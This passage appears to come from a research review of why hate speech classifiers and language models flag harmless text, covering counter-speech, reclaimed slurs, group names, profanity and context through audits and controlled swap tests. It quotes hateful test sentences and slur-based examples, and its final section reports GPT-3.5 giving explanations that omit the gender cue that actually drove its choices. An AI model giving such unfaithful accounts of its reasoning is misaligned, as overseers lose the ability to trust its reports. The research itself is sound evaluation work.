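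*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* suggests that HateCheck may have leaked into Llama-3's training data, because the model did best on it when given no definition of hate speech. This is weak evidence, since Llama-3 also did best without a definition on a dataset of real posts. It also got about 94% of one kind of counter-speech in HateCheck wrong, which would be odd if it had memorised the labels.

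An experiment in *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) shows the possible effects of exposure more clearly. Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT on part of HateCheck and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose sharply, and it also rose for functions and groups left out of the training data. It didn't rise when they left out whole classes of related functions, such as everything involving negation. Macro-F1 on real tweets fell, and for one hateful tweet with an anti-gay slur, the probability of the correct label dropped from 98% to 0.2%. Training on labelled cases is a much stronger form of exposure than a few copies in pretraining text, so the experiment shows how misleading a suite score can become but doesn't measure how misleading current scores are.

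### Choosing and reporting a suite

For someone who wants to test a detector on harmless text that looks hateful, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the definition the detector should apply, and relabel or remove any cases that conflict with it. Give the model the same definition.
2. Choose a suite in the language the detector will handle. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), for example, provides functional tests in Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai.
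3. If the suite's makers used a model to find or filter the cases, name that model and don't use its score to judge how hard the suite is. Test several unrelated models as well.
4. Write some new cases for each important function and keep them private. If a model does much better on the public cases than on equally difficult private ones, it may have seen the public ones before.
5. Report the number of cases and the accuracy for each function, with hateful and non-hateful functions side by side. Add the overall false positive and false negative rates, the prompt, the model version and the test date. For templates, also give the number of distinct sentences.
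6. Read the cases that every model gets wrong, in case the label or the definition is at fault.
7. Test the detector on a random sample of real posts too, since a detector can improve on a suite while getting worse on ordinary text.

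## Errors on counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and mentions of minority groups

When a model flags a harmless text, it may have based its decision on one word rather than the whole sentence. Or the meaning of the text may depend on the writer and the audience, in which case even a better model couldn't classify it reliably from the text alone. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to show people only the text. If they agree that it is harmless, the text contained enough information to classify it correctly.

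### Counter-speech: using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quoting someone also counts as mentioning. "Jews are born greedy" uses a hateful phrase, but "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" only mentions it.

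Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can tell use from mention. They used pairs of hateful statements and expert replies, and a second set of pairs about misinformation. The replies often repeat part of the original statement, and the longest run of words shared by the two averaged 3.4 words.

When asked directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies, and use for mention in 4% of the hateful statements. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake more often, at 7% and 20%. The researchers then asked these models and several older classifiers whether each text was hate speech:

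| System | Replies labelled hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on the ToxiGen dataset | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

HateBERT flagged the replies slightly more often than the hate speech they responded to. Judging by the percentages, this test had only about 90 replies, and the margins of error are between 5 and 10 points. The models are also old. Wang and Song's newer models did very well on HateCheck, although Dragomir's two small ones still struggled with its counter-speech.

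Mistakes on the two tasks tended to occur together. Across the hate and misinformation data, GPT-4 labelled 15.8% of replies harmful when it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% when it had not. Gligorić and colleagues take this to mean that one error leads to the other. It could also mean that some replies are hard to classify on both tasks.

Changing the prompt gave better evidence. The researchers explained to GPT-4 the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, told it that a mention doesn't make a text hateful, and gave it examples. They also told it to reason step by step, deciding between use and mention before choosing a label. The share of replies that it labelled hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements that it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. This suggests that the prompt did more than make GPT-4 more reluctant to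 answer "hate", which would probably have made it miss more of the hateful statements. The explanation alone produced about half of the improvement, as did the examples alone.

So most of these replies contained enough information, and GPT-4 could use it when told what to look for. The results for quotation marks also suggest that the words caused the errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without, even though quotation marks should make it more obvious that a writer is only mentioning a phrase. Only about seven replies had quotation marks, but the misinformation data showed the same pattern, at 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this because the language people quote word for word tends to be harsher than what they would otherwise repeat.

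Some replies are unclear on their own. "What do you mean by being forced fed?" is counter-speech only because it answers a claim about Islam in schools. Excusing everything that looks like a quotation is also risky, because people can disguise their own views as someone else's. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their prompt might let through harmful posts that take the form of counter-speech.

### Reclaimed slurs

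The missing information is a much bigger problem with reclaimed slurs. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". They asked 21 people from the communities that have reclaimed these words how each slur was used and whether they would report the post as hate speech.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. Knowing whether the writer belonged to the group would not have resolved much of the disagreement, since agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the writer did and 0.15 when they assumed the opposite. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and received no training,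 so other annotators might agree more. But these results give little reason to expect any model to find one right answer.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same posts to audit four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. The audit appeared in November 2026, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

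The annotators' majority label served as the correct answer. It was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts, so someone who called every post reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only with a longer prompt that defined the labels. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero at chance level. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly all of them. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers built it to check what people ask chatbots, not to judge social media posts.

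These figures probably make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators disagreed most about the n-word, the slur on which the systems did worst, and a majority vote among people who barely agree is an unreliable standard. Annotators also had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the short prompt didn't give the systems this information. A model that called a slur derogatory without knowing who wrote it may have made a reasonable guess.

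The longer prompt did include this assumption, along with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It raised the F1 score for reclaimed posts for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Since the prompt changed several things at once, we can't tell whether the definitions or the information about the writer helped.

ShieldGemma, by contrast, takes a written policy and gives the probability that a text violates it. When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Much of the gain therefore came from the model flagging less overall, which helps on a test set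 where most posts are reclaimed but makes real abuse easier to miss.

Chance and Chang also identified the words most characteristic of the systems' explanations. With the short prompt, explanations for reclaimed uses of "bitch" featured words like "affectionately" and "playful", while those for the anti-gay slur featured "identity" and "lgbtq". Explanations for the n-word used general terms such as "agency" and "empowerment" and rarely mentioned Black people. With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs relied on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", words taken directly from the definition of "reclaimed".

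The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how the models justified their answers more than the answers themselves. That fits the mixed results. However, a model given definitions can be expected to refer to them, and word counts can't show what led to an answer.

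#### Giving the model information about the writer

If the text isn't enough, developers can give the model more information about the writer. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on detecting reclaimed anti-LGBTQ slurs, supplied the writers' profile descriptions with their tweets. For their entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to guess from each tweet and profile whether the writer was LGBTQ. They trained one classifier on these guesses and combined it with another that classified how the slur was used.

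Adding the guess about users' identity didn't help. On the Italian tweets, macro-F1 was 0.88 for the combined system and 0.90 for an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. On the Spanish tweets, the scores were 0.64 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary classifier also read the profiles, so the comparison doesn't show whether the profiles themselves were useful. Guessing users' sexuality also raises privacy concerns, which Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge.

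The system also labelled several openly hostile Italian tweets as reclaimed, including one whose writer hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay people and lesbians. A reader could understand that tweet without knowing anything about the writer. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that the training data may have contained too few openly hostile uses of certain slurs, or that the signals about the writer outweighed the text. If the first explanation is right, the system linked a slur with harmless use and ignored the rest of the sentence, which is the reverse of the usual mistake.

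#### Slang that people can judge from the text

Much of the language that minority communities use among themselves is easier to judge than a slur, but classifiers still make mistakes on it. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. One toxicity classifier flagged 8% of them, and another flagged 31%. The flagged slang included reclaimed slurs, but also expressions such as "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly.

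Veloso and colleagues kept only sentences that their annotators had marked as harmless, so most of these errors can't be due to missing context. The classifiers probably either hadn't learned the slang or classified it by its ordinary meaning. For example, "cunty" is a compliment in queer slang but closely resembles a sexist slur.

### Mentions of groups and sensitive topics

Models can also produce false positives on texts without slurs or profanity. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three datasets of implicit hate speech, which expresses hate indirectly. They removed texts with profanity and kept 1,200 texts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen, with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts.

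They report precision P and recall R. When the two classes are equally large, the false positive rate follows from these:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

For example, Llama 2 had a precision of 0.595 and a recall of 0.926 on Latent Hatred with one of the prompts, so its false positive rate was about 0.926 × 0.405 / 0.595, or 63%. The table gives the rates calculated this way for two of the five prompts. With one, the model had to fill a gap with "hateful" or "neutral". With the other, it had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give an explanation. Both prompts included six labelled examples.

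| Dataset | Llama 2, fill the gap | Llama 2, explain | Mixtral, fill the gap | Mixtral, explain | GPT-3.5, fill the gap | GPT-3.5, explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 63% | 33% | 99% | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| SBIC | 41% | 26% | 76% | 23% | 8% | 10% |
| ToxiGen | 18% | 6% | 22% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Mixtral's 99% is as one-sided as GPT-J's results on TweetEval-hate, and it came from a prompt with nearly the same label names. Mixtral's bias toward one answer clearly depended on the dataset, so the prompt alone doesn't explain it. With the same wording, Mixtral did far better on ToxiGen. With a third prompt, which offered "A: Yes" and "B: No", it labelled every SBIC text hateful but only 16% of the hateful ToxiGen texts.

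Zhang and colleagues attribute the false positives to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. They cite a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which a model labelled hateful although it only reports a crime. They say the non-hateful texts in Latent Hatred and SBIC mention such groups or topics, while those in ToxiGen are simpler. The headline is clear without further context, so its words probably caused the error.

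This is still only a plausible general explanation, though, because the researchers compared examples from different datasets and didn't change the group or topic within a sentence. One of their harmless ToxiGen examples is about Muslims migrating to the United States, so naming a group isn't enough to cause an error. Latent Hatred may also contain more borderline texts, which would explain why even GPT-3.5 flagged a quarter of its non-hateful ones. These three models are now outdated, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

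### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service and never see the model behind it. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They used four datasets, including HateXplain, which has short posts with openly hateful language, and SBIC, which focuses on implied stereotypes.

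| Service | HateXplain: false positives | HateXplain: missed hate | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service flagged more harmless texts on HateXplain and missed more hate on SBIC. Reliance on explicit words would produce this pattern, because such words are common in HateXplain whether or not a post is hateful, and implied hate often lacks them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the services' default thresholds may also have been too high for one dataset and too low for the other.

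To find which words caused the errors, the researchers used SHAP, which hides different combinations of words in a text and calculates each word's average contribution to the service's score. The words that contributed most to false positives included "gay", "muslim", "jews" and "black", along with slurs and insults. For Google, 26 of the top 50 were names for groups. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed most to missed hate.

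SHAP needs so many queries that the researchers applied it only to texts the services had misclassified. Some words must have pushed the score up in any false positive, but the attributions show that these words were often the names of groups. They can't show whether "gay" raised the score just as much in harmless texts that the services classified correctly.

Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by likely cause. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that it seemed to have flagged for naming a group, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, and at most 10% were reclaimed slurs. The readers were unsure about 9% to 17%, either because they needed more context or because they couldn't see why the service had failed. They considered another 2% to 13% hateful after all. Missing context therefore seems to explain only a minority of the errors on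 these datasets, although the readers knew the original labels and the SHAP results, which may have made them more confident.

The live-streaming site Twitch has its own automated chat filter. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it by sending messages to private channels that only they could see. At the strictest setting, the filter caught only 22% of hateful messages. When they added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, the filter removed every message. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, which Twitch's own guidelines allow. This shows that the rest of a message had little effect once it contained certain words. The figure doesn't estimate how often the filter blocks ordinary chat, because the researchers wrote these messages to test it.

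### Who bears the cost

The error rate varies by group. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hate against Jewish people and 9% of those about people of colour, but only about 1% of those about women or migrants. If a platform removed the flagged replies, people who answer antisemitism would lose theirs more often than people who answer sexism. The replies may differ in what they quote, so this doesn't show that the group's name caused the gap.

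Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services tended to flag harmless text about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. In the most extreme case, Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, only half of which were toxic. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

Some people belong to more than one of these groups. The slang that Veloso and colleagues' classifiers tended to misjudge includes many expressions from drag culture, which Black and Latin American communities largely created. Chance and Chang argue that moderation systems place the greatest burden on Black users, because the systems did worst on the n-word. How much worse they did on it is uncertain, because the annotators disagreed so much about that word.

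When a platform wrongly removes a post, the writer loses an audience, and repeated removals can change how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled users began to censor themselves or withdrew from platforms that had wrongly censored their posts. Removing counter-speech also harms the people it defends, since the reply may disappear while the original insult stays up.

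Making a system less sensitive doesn't solve this, because the people who reclaim a slur are also the people others attack with it. The change to ShieldGemma's policy would have left up some gay users' posts, but also more abuse aimed at them. Users have no say in this trade-off, which the platform makes when it chooses a service and a threshold, often with little guidance from the vendor.

Chance and Chang recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers, and giving the affected communities a role in writing the rules. Reviewers would need to see the conversation and know something about the people in it. The annotators in Chance and Pattichis's study saw only the posts, and they disagreed even when they assumed the writer belonged to their own group.

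## Tests that change one word or topic at a time

The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited often flagged harmless text about minority groups. Error counts can't show that a group's name caused the errors, because texts about different groups also differ in other ways. Suppose a classifier flags all texts that quote an insult and no others. If 30 of 100 harmless texts about Muslims quote an insult, but only 10 of 100 about nurses do, its false positive rate is three times as high for texts about Muslims, even though the word "Muslim" has no effect on the classifier.

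Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates between groups assumes that the dataset's labels are correct and that no group has more borderline texts than another. Group names and hostile wording also tend to occur together. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with a neutral name for one of the minority groups they studied were labeled "hate speech".

A controlled test changes one element of a text and keeps the rest the same. If the model's output then changes consistently, the edit must be the cause.

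### How a controlled test works

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a simple example. A toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. Only one word differs, so that word accounts for the whole difference. For a text x, they measure the average size of such differences:

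$$\text{gap}(x) = \text{average of } |f(x) - f(x')| \text{ over all swapped versions } x'$$

Here f is the classifier's probability that a text is toxic. For the example above, with only one swap, the gap is 0.96.

A test of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. Choose texts whose correct label is known.
2. Change one element, such as a group's name, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Check whether the correct label is still the same.
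4. Give the model both versions with the same prompt and settings. If it picks its answers at random, repeat each query, because its answer to an unchanged text can vary too.
5. Compare the two outputs for each text, then average over many texts.

The third step is the hardest, because changing the group can change whether a comment is an insult. "That's so gay" uses a group's name as an insult, while "That's so straight" does not, so a good classifier should treat them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expect fewer of them among harmless comments than among toxic ones, since most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, while an attack based on a stereotype about one group may not be insulting when aimed at another. They therefore analysed harmless and toxic comments separately.

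Labels can be disputed even for very simple sentences. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined 125 group names with fixed phrases to make over 1.3 million sentences, and ran seven moderation systems on them. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02. For sentences of the form "All [racial slur] are great people", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 or more, and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.14 or less. The slur clearly raised Claude's score, but Fasching and Lelkes regard these sentences as implicit hate speech, which would make Claude's high scores correct.

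A model can also treat every version alike and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every text hateful has a gap of zero, so a model that favors one label as strongly as GPT-J does on TweetEval-hate would look almost perfectly fair.

Hartmann and colleagues ran a swap test on the five commercial services, replacing neutral names for minority groups with names for a dominant group. Names for LGBTQ people raised the hate score for every service, while names for Latin American and Asian people had little effect or lowered it. The researchers didn't find a large effect for Muslims, though they had expected one because Google had high error rates on texts about Muslims. They suggest that other words, such as "Islam", may have caused those errors.

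### Seven groups in identical sentences

In September 2026, Wang and Song applied the same idea to HateCheck, whose templates repeat a sentence for several groups. They used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. They tested four models, all from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

For each group g, they calculated the excess error:

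$$\text{excess}(g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ m(t, g) - \bar{m}(t) \right]$$

Here n is the number of templates, and m(t, g) is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if it doesn't. The term m̄(t) is the average of m for template t over the other six groups. The bracket therefore compares one group with the rest on the same template.

Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" not hateful, but correctly labelled the same sentence hateful when it was about any of the other six groups. For this template, the bracket is 1 − 0 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17, for every other group. If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, the bracket would be zero for every group, because changing the group's name would have made no difference.

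The excess error is the average of these values. On the hateful templates, it measures excess misses. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.8%), and its excess was 8.3 percentage points, so it missed about 1.5% of the same statements about the other groups.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women |
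|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

The excess is clearly above zero for every model except MiniMax, which had the lowest balanced accuracy but treated the groups most alike. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model treats groups alike.

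Some of these swaps may have changed the meaning. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against one individual. "That trans person" draws more attention to the group. HateCheck's annotators accepted the hateful label for both, but other readers might not. Changed meaning can't explain all of the misses, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

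#### False positives

Differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when the sentences differed only in the group they named. GLM flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful HateCheck cases about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, or three to four of the 96 templates. Most of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. They made up 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people.

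On short, clear sentences, these four models rarely call a harmless text hateful because of the group it names. They improve on the detectors of 2020, some of which flagged many neutral mentions of groups. It's less certain that they would do as well on longer posts.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases of counter-speech that quotes hate, but these errors were spread evenly across the groups. The quoted insults seem to have caused them, rather than the groups' names.

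#### Adding a definition

Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. This should have helped if the models' excess misses for women came from not treating women as a protected group. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little, but most of the excess remained.

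Adding HateCheck's definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. HateCheck treats immigrants as a target group, but its definition mentions only "national or ethnic origin", not immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 statements that it had caught without the definition.

The new definition changed how Hy4 treated one group in particular, which is hard to explain by a fixed association between "immigrants" and either label. If every word added a constant amount to the log-odds, as in the toy model of charged words, a new definition would shift the log-odds equally for all groups.

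All four models got the same 26 cases wrong. Most were abuse not aimed at a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". If the models made their mistakes independently, they would share only about 2.7 errors on average, so they apparently all classify by a broader definition of hate than the benchmark uses.

### Masking and adding profanity

Swear words make another useful test, because people can remove them or add them without naming a different group. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, sorted HateCheck cases by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, including slurs. They then made three kinds of change:

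- Masking replaces the profane word with a blank marker, so "The f*cking train is late again" becomes "The [mask] train is late again".
- Tagging replaces it with a marker that identifies it as profanity.
- Adding puts a general swear word at the end of a text that had none.

The tests covered Perspective, Llama Guard 3 (a moderation model), and four general-purpose models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen 3, and Gemma 3.

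Masking sharply raised accuracy on harmless texts with profanity, often to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence that the swear words had caused many of the false positives. Masking also lowered every model's accuracy on hateful texts, while tagging lowered it much less. The models therefore seem to respond to the presence of profanity, and not only to particular words. But the tag contains the word "profanity", which may itself be associated with hate.

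Adding a swear word had little effect on the general-purpose models' accuracy on hateful texts, but it often caused them to misclassify harmless texts as hateful.

Masking a word or adding profanity can change the correct label. If a slur is the only word in a sentence that identifies the target, masking it may leave a sentence that isn't hateful, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Adding profanity can make a neutral sentence sound hostile, as when a swear word follows "An immigrant family moved in next door." Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers to the edited text.

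Ye and colleagues conclude that profanity shifts the models' attention away from the meaning of the text. However, they measured only accuracy, not attention, which is the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the words in its input. Other explanations would fit their results equally well. Accuracy also hides some changes in the models' classifications, because a text that a model starts to classify correctly cancels out one that it starts to classify wrongly.

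They also asked the models to reason briefly before answering, which seemed to help the larger models more than the smaller ones. But the prompt told the models to check for profanity first, which could have led them to give profanity more weight, so the experiment is a poor test of reasoning in general.

#### Profanity and examples in the prompt

On a second dataset, REACT, Ye and colleagues compared prompts with and without labelled examples. REACT has texts about several groups in different languages, with separate labels for hate and profanity. The table shows average accuracy without examples and then with them:

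| Model | Harmless, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Hateful, no profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% → 82% | 98% → 95% | 57% → 84% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88% → 72% | 98% → 95% | 64% → 85% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 77% → 88% | 97% → 98% | 74% → 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% → 75% | 97% → 99% | 77% → 79% |

Labelled examples made the two 8-billion-parameter models much better at detecting hate without profanity, but also made them mislabel more harmless profanity as hate. Their results on harmless texts without profanity barely changed. The examples seem to have made these models more likely to answer "hate" in general, which mostly affected texts that were already borderline. Qwen 3 14B improved on all three kinds of text, so labelled examples don't always make a model worse at judging harmless profanity.

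Results on REACT also cast doubt on Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Llama Guard 3 is more robust than the other models. It did best on harmless profanity in HateCheck, but on harmless profanity in REACT it was right only 77% of the time without examples and 71% with them, which put it at or near the bottom.

### False positives without offensive words

Profanity and slurs can't explain every false positive. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* collected about 78,000 comments that human annotators had not labelled hateful, offensive or toxic, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by whether they contained insults, slurs or profanity. It then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic, a broader category than hateful. The percentages below combine the paper's counts from three datasets.

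| How GPT-4o answered | False positive rate with offensive terms | False positive rate without | Share of false positives without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 7% | 42% |
| Rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 32% | 2% | 24% |
| Rating of 3 or more | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The reported share without offensive terms is roughly half, but it ranges from a quarter to just over half depending on how GPT-4o gives its answer.

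With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o was almost eight times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained offensive terms. Many of its false positives were still comments without such terms, because 84% of the harmless comments had none.

Comments sorted as having "no offensive terms" could still contain words linked with toxicity, such as "immigrants" or "Muslim", because the sorting looked only for insults, slurs and profanity. Word associations less easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." None of these words has an obvious link with toxicity, but together they sound like one side of an argument.

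#### Measuring the topics a model associates with a comment

The researchers suspected that models imagine a hostile setting for short comments like this one. To test the idea, they took false positives of fewer than ten words, without offensive terms, from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. They asked the same model who had probably written each comment and in what situation. A separate language model turned the comment, the imagined scenario and a list of topic words into lists of numbers, so that the researchers could calculate how similar they were. For each topic, the gap is

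$$g = \text{similarity}(\text{topic}, \text{scenario}) - \text{similarity}(\text{topic}, \text{comment})$$

and the topic amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one:

$$I = P(g > 0) - P(g < 0)$$

If the scenarios are closer to politics than the comments are in 80% of cases and further from it in 20%, the index for politics is 0.6. The index ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores the size of each gap.

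A topic can have a high index without being related to errors. The prompt mentions online comments, so the models often associated comments with social media regardless of their content. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure for harmless comments that the model had labelled correctly, and subtracted the resulting index from the one for false positives. If the index for politics is 0.6 for false positives and 0.4 for correct answers, the difference is 0.2.

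The difference was especially large for debate, conspiracy and politics in GPT-4 Turbo's scenarios, and much smaller for racial groups. GPT-4 Turbo produced fewer false positives than the other two models, but its errors were more strongly linked to particular topics.

This comparison has the same weakness as error counts on natural text. The comments a model wrongly flags may be more argumentative than those it labels correctly. A model that infers a political quarrel may therefore be responding to the comment's tone rather than adding a topic the comment doesn't contain.

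#### Changing the topic in a prefix

To test whether the topic affects the model's toxicity rating, the researchers put different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". They counted a comment as flagged if the model rated it highly toxic.

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
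|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The effects are small in absolute terms. Politics raised GPT-4 Turbo's false positive rate by 0.26 percentage points, or 13 comments out of 5,000. The largest effect was on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which flagged more than twice as many comments when the writer was a Republican as it did in the neutral version. These are older models, and newer ones may respond differently.

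The introductions change the speaker as well as the topic, so the effect of "politics" may partly come from the speaker being a politician. The Democrat and Republican versions differ only in the speaker, yet for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama the difference between them was about as large as any effect of the topic. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that in hate speech detection, too, cues about a speaker's ethnicity can reverse a model's classification, more often for some ethnicities than others. One cue, described in an earlier version of the paper (2024), was to write "The [ethnicity] person said" before a quoted text. Larger models were less affected.

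An introduction can also legitimately change what a comment means. For example, "Can you read?" is ruder when a politician says it in a debate than when a colleague says it while holding up a blurry printout.

Word associations probably don't fully explain these results, but they could still be part of the explanation. The word "politics" or "Republican" in an introduction might push the verdict towards "toxic" as a swear word does, only less strongly. To test this, researchers could introduce the same topic in several ways without using those words. If the effect stayed the same, the topic would be a better explanation than any single word.

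### What each kind of change can establish

Masking a word tests whether the model's verdict depends on it, while adding a word tests whether it is enough to change the verdict. The two tests can give different results. A model might flag "I hate those f*cking immigrants" with or without the swear word, but also flag a harmless sentence once a swear word is added.

Swapping group names measures only the difference between names. If all seven names in Wang and Song's test raised a model's chance of answering "hate" by the same amount, the excess error would be zero for every group. Detecting this shared association would require a version of the sentences that names a group that rarely attracts hate, such as plumbers. That swap could change the correct label of a hateful sentence, but not of a harmless one.

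Prefixes are best for testing context because they leave the comment intact. However, they make it harder to identify which part of the context matters, since a natural introduction usually contains several pieces of information.

None of these tests can show where a model learned an association. They also change texts one at a time, but domain-label bias depends on the vocabulary of a whole dataset. A swear word that causes false positives in individual sentences might be too rare in a test set to shift the label prior much.

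### Can a model explain its own verdict?

A model's explanation of why it called a text hateful may not describe what caused the verdict, although asking for one is easier than running these tests. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Walk the Talk?* by asking GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still didn't mention gender.

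Matton and colleagues turned this into a general measure. For each piece of information in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. They define the faithfulness of the explanations as the correlation between the two. Faithfulness is high if the model mostly cites what influences its answers, and low if it leaves out an important influence, as in the nurse example.

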